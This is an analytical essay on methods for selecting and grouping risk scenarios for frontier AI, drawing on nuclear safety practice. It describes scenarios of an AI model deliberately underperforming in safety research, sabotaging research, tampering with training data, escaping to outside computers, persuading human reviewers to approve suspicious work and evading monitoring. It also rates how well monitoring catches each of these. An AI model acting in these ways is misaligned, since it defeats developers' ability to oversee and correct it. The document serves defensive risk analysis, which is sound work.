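The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk. Small leaks can matter more than large ones because they happen more often. Suppose a large leak happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and a small one once in 1,000, and emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 leaks of either size. Small leaks would then cause ten times as many meltdowns. Large leaks would be the greater danger only if cooling were more than ten times as likely to fail after a large leak as after a small one.

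Few people acted on this finding at first. According to the NRC, strong criticism of the study's calculations led it to set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. His committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for playing down the uncertainty. The NRC accepted the committee's conclusions and told its staff to use PRA with caution, which discouraged them from using it at all.

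Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A pump failure had shut the reactor down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but stuck open. Coolant escaped through the valve as it would through a small break. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. From another instrument, they concluded that the system contained too much water, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

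The emergency cooling system could have kept the core covered if the operators had left it alone. In a large break, the loss of water is obvious and the equipment starts automatically, so the operators have few early decisions to make. A small leak can continue for hours while the instruments mislead them. The regulators had chosen the accident that was worst for the pipes and pumps, but a smaller accident was harder for the operators to understand.

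Planning for the fixed accident had still been useful. Engineers had designed the containment building with a large break in mind, and it held in almost all of the radioactive material. Afterwards, the NRC paid more attention to severe accidents and human factors.

The nearest AI equivalents are lists of compulsory risks, such as the four in the EU's Code of Practice. These lists require developers to analyse certain dangers regardless of their estimated probability. But they can draw attention away from less dramatic dangers, as the large pipe break did. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorist threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

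Some evidence supports this view. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told her they had begun using AI years ago, and describes its use in combat and daily operations. She also cites a US Government Accountability Office finding, published in November 2026, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, when the office's investigators prompted them.

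This shows that conventional attacks deserve some analysis, but not that they are the larger risk. Boko Haram killed many people before it had AI, and an investigator who gets a plan from a chatbot has not shown that it is better than what an attacker could find elsewhere. The Reactor Safety Study could compare large and small breaks because its analysts had estimated the frequency of both. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted bombings and pandemics.

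### A defined attacker

Nuclear regulators also have to decide how strong an attack a plant must withstand. Any estimate of the chance that terrorists will attack a particular plant next year would be little more than a guess, so the NRC specifies the attackers instead. This specification, called the *design basis threat*, covers a group of well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC publishes a general description but keeps details such as the size of the group confidential. Mock attackers regularly test each plant's guards.

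With a fixed attacker, an owner can decide whether to reject a scenario by asking only whether the attacker could carry it out, not whether they would want to. This avoids the mistake of rounding very small chances down to zero, which Brookings (2020) attributes to probability-based thinking. Brookings gives the example of US aviation and law enforcement authorities, who before September 2001 did not act on warnings about aircraft being used as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

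However, the design basis threat did not include a hijacked airliner before 2001 either. If whoever writes the specification overlooks a kind of attack, every owner who follows it will overlook it too.

The NRC also leaves some attackers out deliberately. Since 1967, owners have not had to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. The NRC's predecessor adopted this rule after an objector argued that a planned plant in Florida could be a target for Cuba. In 2007 the NRC decided not to add aircraft attacks to the design basis threat, mainly because it considered them a matter for aviation security and the armed forces. But two years later it required the designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit one. So an attack that guards are not required to defeat can still be analysed.

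Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, the third level in its scale of AI safety measures. The security measures are meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, but Anthropic excluded two kinds of attacker that it did not expect these measures to stop.

| | US nuclear plants | Anthropic's ASL-3 security |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the defences must stop | A trained, armed group, possibly with inside help; vehicle bombs; cyberattacks | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods |
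| Attackers left out | Enemy states; attacks by aircraft | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically; sophisticated insiders |
| Who deals with the rest | The armed forces and aviation security | Nobody named in the standard |

Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. ASL-3 excludes them from the threats it covers, although they are the insiders best placed to steal a model. A nuclear plant's owner, by contrast, has to plan for an insider who helps the attackers.

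Anthropic excluded state programmes because it judged that its models were unlikely to add much to what a state could already do. This is plausible for chemical and biological weapons, because a large state has its own laboratories and experts, but less convincing for theft of the model's weights. A state that stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, use it for other purposes, or let others have a copy. An analyst who studied only what the state itself might do with a weapon would miss those scenarios.

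How analysts describe the attacker also affects what they investigate. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assumes that people seeking known chemical or biological weapons have few resources, and much of its analysis concerns whether they could get around its filters. For new weapons it assumes better-resourced teams, so the main issue is whether the model could help people who are already capable. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet do so, and the only current safeguard it lists for that threat is continued monitoring of the model's abilities. It rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

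Excluding an attacker from the analysis is reasonable if someone else is responsible for stopping them. Nuclear plant owners can rely on the armed forces to deal with an enemy state, but an AI company may have no such arrangement. If it excludes an attacker because its own defences are too weak, it may be leaving out one of the most dangerous. The company could still analyse what that attacker would do with a stolen model, just as reactor designers analyse the effects of an aircraft crash even though they are not expected to stop the aircraft.

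### Working back from a catastrophe

A team can also begin with the disaster and look for ways in which AI might cause it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, takes this approach. Version 1.1 starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could produce them, and identifies the abilities a model would need in each scenario. The thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario.

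Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the first framework for considering only deliberate misuse and for leaving the word "uniquely" unclear. Suppose a gang needs 100 people to run a large fraud, and a model reduces this to 20. The model does not uniquely enable "a large fraud", because the gang could commit the fraud without AI, but it does uniquely enable "a large fraud run by 20 people". The same evidence can therefore put a model above or below the threshold, depending on how the analyst words the scenario.

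Meta has since replaced this document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses the wider test of whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. A model that could do so after release reaches the High threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold if developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario. It also reaches that threshold under the earlier, narrower wording, if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce its risk in that setting. Under the new wording, the model in the fraud example would probably count even if the gang could have managed without it.

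Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it meets four criteria. Three closely resemble OpenAI's: the outcome must be net new, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The fourth, plausibility, requires both a causal pathway and at least one threat scenario that Meta can simulate. The simulation requirement excludes some of the more far-fetched scenarios, but it can also exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to test, as OpenAI's measurability requirement does. Meta lists some further outcomes for research but does not treat them as catastrophic under the framework until it can measure them rigorously.

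Meta publishes its outcomes and brief descriptions of the scenarios, but withholds the detailed steps. The following examples are shortened.

| Area | Outcome | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software cause mass casualties or large financial losses | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, at much lower cost |
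| Cybersecurity | Fraud and extortion cause harm on a similar scale | A model automates most of the work, from choosing victims to moving the money |
| Chemical and biological | Known weapons of medium impact spread to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough scientific ability to complete complex work |
| Loss of control | A developer can no longer evaluate safety before release | A model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use |

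Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change more slowly than the abilities of AI models, so a framework based on outcomes will last longer. For example, a team that begins with a mass poisoning would still have to revise its scenarios whenever a model learns to use a new tool, but it could keep the same list of outcomes.

Most developers base their biological safety thresholds on capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that capabilities are a less direct measure of risk but are easier to measure. An outcome-based threshold is tied to the final harm, but a developer then has to find out whether access to a model would help someone complete a whole scenario, which is much harder than testing biological knowledge.

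The weakness of Meta's approach is that it covers only disasters that someone has already listed. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and draws on incidents and near misses, but it accepts that it cannot anticipate every threat. A team that began with mass casualties and large financial losses would probably miss a scenario in which people slowly lost influence over their institutions.

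The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, also works backwards. In a pre-mortem, a team supposes that a project or policy has failed and asks what went wrong. The researchers, including Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, looked for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a first major attack. They made nine falsifiable predictions and wrote two hypothetical scenarios. They focus on choices people make before an attack, whereas Meta's analysts mainly ask what a model would need to be able to do.

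In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper described the terrorism study as an attempt to pick one of the more dramatic ways in which things could change. The researchers did not choose terrorism by calculating that it was the most likely disaster. Casper hoped the study would help prevent an attack or, if one happened, help people respond well enough to prevent another. The study's severity floor, which he said came from frontier AI laws, matches California's.

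Some of the predictions may be hard to disprove. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a closed model with poor safeguards. The main exception to this prediction would be an attack involving a closed model with good safeguards, but after a disaster many people would conclude that the safeguards must have been poor. The prediction would be more informative if the researchers stated in advance which safeguards count as good.

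Casper also expects cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and he notes that companies and government institutes already concentrate on these. An analyst who starts from dangers that institutions already study can examine them more closely, but is unlikely to discover that the institutions chose the wrong ones. Juelich's interviews about Boko Haram are useful here because they begin with what terrorists have done with AI.

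Meta treats loss of control differently from its other areas. Many of the possible harms are hard to foresee, so Meta asks which means of control would have to fail first rather than trying to list the harms. It found that many disaster scenarios involve the same failures, and it currently concentrates on two: a developer losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and to monitor it in use. A team can analyse these failures without knowing exactly what a model would do afterwards.

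### From losses to unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applies this idea to a whole system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The earlier example of a phishing attack on an electricity company can illustrate STPA's four stages.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a regional power cut. It then identifies the hazards, which in STPA are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that an unauthorised person can send commands to grid equipment. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that unauthorised people must not be able to send such commands.

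Next, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives instructions, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. In the example, the security desk can block an employee's account, and it receives alerts from the company's network. Managers control the desk by setting its rules and budget.

In the third stage of STPA, the team asks four standard questions about each instruction, or *control action*, to find out how it could be unsafe.

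| Question | Blocking an employee's account |
|---|---|
| What if nobody takes the action? | An intruder continues to use the account |
| What if someone takes it when it is harmful? | The desk locks out the engineer who is keeping the grid stable during a storm |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The desk blocks the account after the intruder has moved to another one |
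| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The desk restores the account before anyone has removed the intruder |

The last stage is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are called *loss scenarios*. The desk might block the account too late because the alert was slow, because the staff thought the activity was routine maintenance, or because a manager had to approve the decision and was asleep. No equipment has failed in the last two cases, so an analyst who began with a list of broken components might miss them. Asking about harmful blocking also reveals a danger that the safeguard itself creates.

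In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. Other AI models and human reviewers monitor the agent. Mylius noted that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

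Mylius found possible organisational, human and technical causes. Staff might detect a theft but delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish important research, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. On the technical side, for example, a safeguard might fail because of a software bug while the system has no way to check whether it worked.

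These causes add to an earlier safety case for the same situation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The earlier one was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete, so the comparison is not a strict test of STPA. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes, and other systematic methods might have done as well. A stronger reason to use STPA is that its fixed questions prompt the analyst to consider late and badly timed actions as well as missing ones. The diagram also includes managers and reviewers as well as software.

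Better evidence that the method is practical comes from Google. Two engineers there, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of an online service. Mylius reports that they found defects, and that fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and the service was not an advanced AI model.

### Ranking what STPA finds

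Specialists in PRA object that STPA produces a long list of scenarios without showing which matter most. For a system with 25 control actions, the four standard questions give 100 combinations. If half are unsafe and each of those has three possible causes, the team has 150 loss scenarios and no probabilities to rank them by. Touzet and colleagues list STPA as a useful tool for building AI scenarios but argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs.

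Leveson replies that the missing probabilities would often be meaningless. Nobody can measure the chance that a designer misunderstood a requirement or that a manager will overrule a safety officer. Analysts who insist on numbers therefore have to invent them or leave such causes out, which in effect assigns those causes a probability of zero. If a team needs a ranking, Leveson suggests ranking hazards by how severe the loss would be and how far designers could eliminate or control the hazard, instead of by likelihood. Mylius makes a similar argument for AI, where data are sparse and quantitative methods can break down for unprecedented events.

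This answer works well for engineers still designing a system. They can often remove a cause with little effort without knowing how likely it is, for example by giving the security team the power to shut an agent down. It is less helpful to a team that has time to analyse only 10 of the 150 scenarios. If all of them could end in the same power cut, they are equally severe, so the team can't use severity to choose among them.

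A team can shorten the list by pursuing, at the third stage, only the unsafe actions that could lead to the losses it cares about most. Mylius recommends this when earlier threat modelling has identified hazards of particular concern. The team still needs a detailed diagram of the control structure, and it must already have decided which losses matter.

Mylius had to make the same kind of choice in the demonstration, concentrating on one of 18 hazards and tracing only four unsafe control actions to their causes. Mylius chose these four to show a range of causes and did not claim that they were the most important.

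A team could also use a record of which unsafe actions lead to which hazards, and begin with the actions that contribute to the most hazards, without estimating any probabilities. Mylius links a delayed shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards, and a reviewer's mistaken approval to 10. These counts depend on how finely the analyst divides the hazards, and an action linked to one terrible hazard might deserve attention before one linked to several minor ones. The team should therefore compare counts only among actions that threaten losses of similar severity.

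## Grouping scenarios so that one analysis covers many

A team that has time to analyse only 10 of 150 loss scenarios may still cover most of them, because many scenarios succeed or fail for the same reason. If an electricity company's security desk can block a stolen account within minutes, it stops an intruder whether they want to cut the power, copy customer records or demand a ransom. The team can then learn much of what it needs to know about all three scenarios by studying the desk once.

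### How nuclear analysts group initiating events

A reactor can shut down unexpectedly for hundreds of reasons, but it has only a few ways of staying cool afterwards. PRA analysts therefore group initiating events by the response they require from the plant. For example, the main water supply pumps may stop, the condenser that turns steam back into water may lose its vacuum, or valves in the steam line may close. Each event prevents the plant from removing heat in the normal way, so it needs the same emergency pumps, and analysts can draw one event tree for all three.

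The analysts add up the frequencies of the events in the group and model the plant's response to the most demanding one, called the *bounding scenario*. Suppose the three events happen 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 times a year. The valve closure is the rarest and the most demanding, and emergency cooling would fail after 1 in 100,000 closures. The analysts would apply that failure rate to all three events and estimate 0.25 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents a year. If cooling were ten times more reliable after the other two events, the true figure would be 7 × 10⁻⁷. The analysts would have drawn one tree instead of three, but their estimate would be about three and a half times too high.

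The US standard for PRA lets analysts group events that are similar in how the plant responds, which equipment has to work, how much time there is, and how the event affects operators and safety systems. If the events are not similar in these ways, the worst one's effects must bound those of all the others. Events that could release far more radioactive material, such as a leak that bypasses the containment, need their own groups. According to a passage of the standard on GlobalSpec, understanding how the plant responds to a reasonably complete set of initiating events is also the foundation for modelling other hazards. An analyst who studies earthquakes can therefore reuse much of this work.

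Reactor designers treat grouping as a task in its own right. For example, GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.2* (2025) is devoted to identifying, categorising and grouping the initiating events of one new reactor.

A bounding analysis saves the most work when the plant can cope with the worst scenario in a group, because it can then cope with the rest. If it can't cope with the worst one, the analysts have learned little about the milder scenarios and may have to split the group.

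### Common-cause failure

Grouping also shows where several defences share a weakness. A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause disables several components that are meant to back each other up. Fukushima Daiichi had spare emergency generators in case one failed, but a single tsunami flooded most of them.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of a component's failures comes from causes that also disable its duplicates. If each of two pumps fails with probability *p*, then:

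P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail 1 time in 10,000. With β at 10 per cent, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, since the common cause would disable it too. The NRC's handbook on risk assessment sorts duplicate components into common-cause component groups for this purpose.

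Conclusions about different scenarios can also be wrong together. Suppose a team analyses eight AI scenarios and concludes that each is blocked, with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about each. If the eight conclusions are independent, there is a 7.7 per cent chance that at least one is wrong and almost no chance that all of them are. But if all eight rest on one finding, such as that the model has no hidden goals, the team has only one reassuring result, although its summary would list eight. The chance of any error is then only 1 per cent, but an error would make all eight conclusions wrong at once.

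### Grouping AI scenarios by shared safeguard

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic divides its sabotage threat model into eight pathways. Six concern its own operations, where a model might do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage selected parts of it, plant weaknesses in code, tamper with the training data of later models, escape to outside computers, or run unsupervised inside the company. The other two concern sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments.

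Each of these pathways leads to an intermediate outcome, short of mass deaths, that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to pass through one of these outcomes, or through a similar one that "can be addressed with the same mitigating factors". This resembles the nuclear rule, but it groups scenarios by safeguards and other mitigating factors instead of by the plant's response. If the eight pathways cover the risk, a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance against scenarios that nobody has analysed separately.

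For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It then rates the strength of each reason for thinking the pathway unlikely. The table shows five of the eight pathways.

| Pathway | Frequency of misbehaviour | Complexity | Reassurance from the model's lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
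| Widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tampering with later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Running unsupervised inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

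A model would need consistent dangerous goals to misbehave frequently, and Anthropic's tests should have revealed such goals. Complex misbehaviour gives the model many chances to make a visible mistake. For pathways that require little frequent or complex misbehaviour, Anthropic says it has to rely more on safeguards specific to the pathway.

The more often a model has to act, the more likely monitoring is to catch it. If monitoring catches 2 per cent of attempts, a model that has to act 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of being caught at least once, compared with 2 per cent for a model that has to act only once. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on an earlier model similarly found strong reassurance against pathways that need long, reliable execution and less against one-off actions.

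The calculation assumes that the 200 attempts are independent. If the monitoring system cannot recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, it will miss every attempt of that kind. Deliberate underperformance raises this problem because each piece of poor work can look like an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic rates monitoring as weak against it.

Anthropic says four factors also matter to most of the pathways: expectations from before training, its tests of the model's goals, its safeguards, and its findings about the model's limits. It adds that a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially. A team that checked these four factors thoroughly would learn more than one that wrote eight separate reports and took the factors for granted in each.

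The number of groups has varied. METR's review of the pilot report lists nine pathways, including leaks that sabotage the developer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, has six, and the August risk report has eight again. The April update leaves out the two pathways that involve other organisations because Anthropic had released the model only to a small set of customers. Anthropic could therefore exclude every scenario in both groups for the same reason, which saved a good deal of work but would also have made any mistake about customers' use more serious.

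### Grouping by shared bottleneck

For cyberattacks, an analyst can group scenarios by the step that attackers find hardest. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drew on databases of major incidents and consulted experts. They chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it stops working), favouring types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

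The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then divided each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final aim, and looked for *bottlenecks*, which are stages that are hard for the attacker because they take a lot of time, money or skill. They identified these by using detailed records of past breaches and asking experts to compare the resources each stage requires. The aim was to find where AI could make attacks faster, cheaper or easier (Google DeepMind, 2025).

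Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work: 5 to choose a victim, 80 to find a way in and 15 to steal the data. A model that chooses the victim instantly saves the attacker 5 hours, while one that finds a way in ten times faster saves 72. An evaluator who measures how much a model helps with finding a way in therefore learns something about every attack with the same bottleneck, whoever the victim is.

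Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that targeted the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Current models score far higher, but the differences between tasks are still instructive. The model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but in only 6 per cent of attempts at exploiting software flaws. Existing evaluations had concentrated on exploiting flaws and often overlooked evasion. If the researchers had grouped scenarios by the skills that evaluators usually test, they might have missed the model's greater success at evasion.

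The seven types overlap, so an incident can belong to two groups. Rodriguez and colleagues give a ransomware attack on a lender as an example of phishing, although ransomware in general comes under malware. The overlap is harmless when choosing what to test, but adding up the groups' frequencies would count some incidents twice.

### Grouping by shared capability

A capability threshold groups scenarios by what an attacker, or the AI system itself, needs the model to be able to do. If a model lacks an ability that a hundred scenarios depend on, one test can rule out all hundred for that model. Evaluators do not have to know who the attacker is or how the defences work.

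Anthropic treats its model Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the threshold for new ones. But it says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The label "below the threshold" can therefore cover both a model that is useless for new weapons and one that might already be dangerous.

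Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss the risk from combining them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that developers treat capabilities in isolation and ignore how they interact, how attackers behave and what the target is. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an unaided attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, so the attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If the threshold for each step were 50 per cent, a model that raised each chance to 30 per cent would pass as safe, but the attack would succeed 9 per cent of the time.

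Scenarios that depend on the same ability can need different defences. A model that finds software flaws could help someone rob a bank or sabotage a water company. The bank may be able to reverse the transfers, but the water company can't recall contaminated water that people have already drunk.

### Choosing representatives from many combinations

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted to estimate the economic damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They described each attack by its actor, its target and its method, or "vector". Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), counts 560 combinations of these three features, of which the team modelled nine.

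They narrowed the list by favouring attacks that had been common in the past, removing unrealistic ones such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, keeping only those in which AI would help noticeably, and removing near-duplicates. They also grouped infrastructure sectors into four types of target by how attackers get in, what they want and what disruption would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a similar starting point in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), which advises companies to base their threat models on established descriptions of the steps in an attack.

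Some of the nine scenarios are deliberately almost the same. Two ransomware scenarios differ only in whether the victim is a small or a large company, and two sabotage scenarios differ only in the size of the facility. The researchers kept these pairs separate because merging them would have hidden whether AI would let attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

The results support caution about merging scenarios. In the models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but there was no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more. An analyst who had studied only the weakest attackers therefore could not have inferred the effect on the others. This finding depends on the models' estimates, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

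Murray and colleagues' principles suit their purpose, since common attacks probably cause most of the economic damage in an ordinary year. The principles suit a team studying unlikely catastrophes much less well, because favouring what has happened before would remove most of that team's list at the start.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to describe risks that does not depend on past frequency. Chin uses seven dimensions:

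- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the AI system causes harm by succeeding or by failing;
- whether humans, AI or both are the source;
- whether one agent or several are involved;
- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact;
- whether the harm spreads beyond those directly involved;
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin applies them to six catastrophic risks, from weapons and cyberattacks to gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict.

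The options Chin lists for the dimensions allow 192 combinations. A team could use these to check whether all its chosen scenarios are of one kind, such as deliberate attacks by humans using a single AI system. Chin included three of the six risks partly because they had distinct combinations. But sharing a combination is a poor reason to analyse two scenarios together. Chin gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the same combination, but a safeguard against the theft of radioactive material would not stop a chemical attack.

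### How the division changes the answer

How a team divides its scenarios can determine which ones it studies. Suppose AI-assisted phishing has a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of causing a regional power cut, and the team discards any scenario with a chance below 10⁻⁶. If the team wrote a separate scenario for each of 100 electricity companies, all equally likely to be the victim, each scenario would have a chance of 10⁻⁷. The team would then discard all of them, even though their combined chance is ten times the cut-off.

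Merging has the opposite effect. A team could combine 1,000 unrelated scenarios at 10⁻⁸ each and get a group at 10⁻⁵, which it would have to keep. This wastes time, because one analysis cannot cover scenarios that have nothing in common. But it is the less serious mistake, since the team can split the group later, whereas it is unlikely to return to scenarios it has discarded.

The division also affects the probability estimates. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies in which people assigned probabilities to a set of categories. The answers leaned towards equal probabilities for every category, so people gave the same event a different probability when the researchers divided the possibilities differently. Fox and Clemen called this *partition dependence*. They suggested that people start by giving each category the same probability and then adjust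 too little for what they know. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it appeared even among leading experts in decision analysis.

For example, suppose an analyst believes that insiders commit 10 per cent of thefts of model weights, but starts by giving every category on a form an equal share and adjusts only halfway towards that belief. If the form has two categories, insiders and outsiders, the analyst starts at 50 per cent for insiders and stops at 30. If the form splits outsiders into criminals, corporate spies, terrorists and states, the analyst starts at 20 per cent and stops at 15. The estimate halves even though the analyst has learned nothing new about insiders.

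Partition dependence may have influenced MIT FutureTech's expert ranking of 24 AI risks. The form listed five levels of harm, so dividing the probability equally among them would have given catastrophe 20 per cent. The experts' average probability of catastrophe without new measures was within four percentage points of that figure for four of the five top-ranked risks. This effect could be one reason the experts' figures were so much higher than those from forecasting tournaments. A team can check its own work for the effect by giving two groups of experts lists that are divided differently and comparing the totals.

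Because of partition dependence, experts who judged each of the 100 companies separately might give figures above 10⁻⁷, and their answers could add up to far more than 10⁻⁵. Splitting a scenario can make the team discard a real risk if someone divides a total among the parts, or exaggerate it if experts estimate each part separately.

### Group before screening, by what would stop the scenario

A team should group its scenarios before discarding any, and it should put scenarios in the same group if the same thing would stop them.

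The order matters because a cut-off is meaningful only for a danger taken as a whole. The basis for grouping matters because the analysis has to hold for every scenario in the group. A finding that the security desk usually blocks stolen accounts in time applies to every scenario that depends on the desk, but a team that learns a model can write convincing messages still doesn't know which scenarios would succeed. Grouping by safeguard also shows where a single failure would make many scenarios possible at once, which is what a team most needs to know about common causes.

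In the phishing example, the team would ask which safeguards could stop the message from causing a power cut at each company. Suppose 95 companies rely on a mail filter and a security desk, while five can also disconnect their grid equipment from the office network in seconds. The team would analyse the 95 as one group, at 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. The other five form a group at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the cut-off. The team could drop that group and explain why, but it should still add up the figures for all the groups it drops.

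Capability and bottleneck groupings are still useful, even though they don't establish whether the defences would hold. A team can use a capability threshold to decide when a set of scenarios needs attention, and a bottleneck to choose which ability to test.

If several safeguards apply to a scenario, the team can list it under each of them, as long as it counts the scenario's frequency only once. Other scenarios have no safeguard. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't block users who remove the model's refusals. These scenarios belong in their own group, which the team should look at early because nothing would limit the damage.

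A filter that stops a novice may not stop a team of experts who can divide their request into harmless-looking questions. The nuclear standard handles a similar problem by requiring that the same equipment be enough for every event in a group. An AI team would likewise have to put novices and experts in separate groups, even though both face the same filter.

### When a bounding scenario misleads

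Once a team has grouped similar scenarios, it has to choose which one to analyse. The worst scenario is a safe choice only if it is the worst in every respect that matters. A large pipe break would be the most severe test of a reactor's emergency cooling, but the small leak at Three Mile Island was harder for the operators to understand.

The most complex of Anthropic's pathways can't safely stand for the rest. Anthropic rates monitoring as moderate against targeted sabotage, which is highly complex, but weak against widespread underperformance, which is simple. Someone who analysed only the sabotage, assuming that a company able to detect an elaborate plot could detect a simple one, would be too reassured about the underperformance.

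The most harmful scenario may also be the hardest to carry out, so analysing it alone may not cover the others. New biological weapons could kill more people than known ones, but in February Anthropic was using filters against known weapons and only monitoring its model's ability to help with new ones. A team that treated new weapons as the bounding case and studied only those might have decided that it needed no filters.

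A bounding scenario can also exaggerate a risk so much that it distorts the team's priorities. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, each with a chance of 10⁻⁴ a year. One would kill 10,000 people and the other 99 would kill ten each. If the team applies the worst death toll to the whole group, it gets 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. The correct figure is about 1.1. The group would then rank above another group with a realistic estimate of 50 deaths a year. A nuclear plant's owner can accept this error if the plant still meets its safety goal. A team that uses the figures to decide what to study next should take the extreme scenario out of the group and estimate it separately.

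Finally, the worst scenario in a group can change. A new model may make a scenario easy that was once too difficult for any attacker, and attackers who learn which scenario the defences were built around can choose another. A team that relies on a bounding scenario should therefore record why it considered that scenario the worst, so that it can tell when the reason no longer holds.

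## Weighing what an analysis would cost and change

Two groups of scenarios can be equally dangerous but not equally worth analysing, because a team may already know what it will do about one of them, or be unable to do anything about it. People often discuss this by asking whether a risk is "tractable", a word they use for three different properties.

A scenario can be *measurable*, meaning someone can test how close a model is to making it possible. Anthropic meant this when it called AI research "more tractable to assess" than other fields. It can be *preventable*, as when an electricity company disconnects its grid equipment from the office network. Or a scenario can be *decision-relevant*, meaning studying it could change what somebody does.

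Scenarios often have some of these properties but not others. For example, evaluators can measure how well a model with published weights writes malware, but nobody can recall the copies. Decision-relevance matters most to a team choosing what to analyse, and decision theory offers a way to measure it.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is how much better a team can expect its decision to turn out if it does an analysis first. In terms of costs:

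value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of choosing after the analysis

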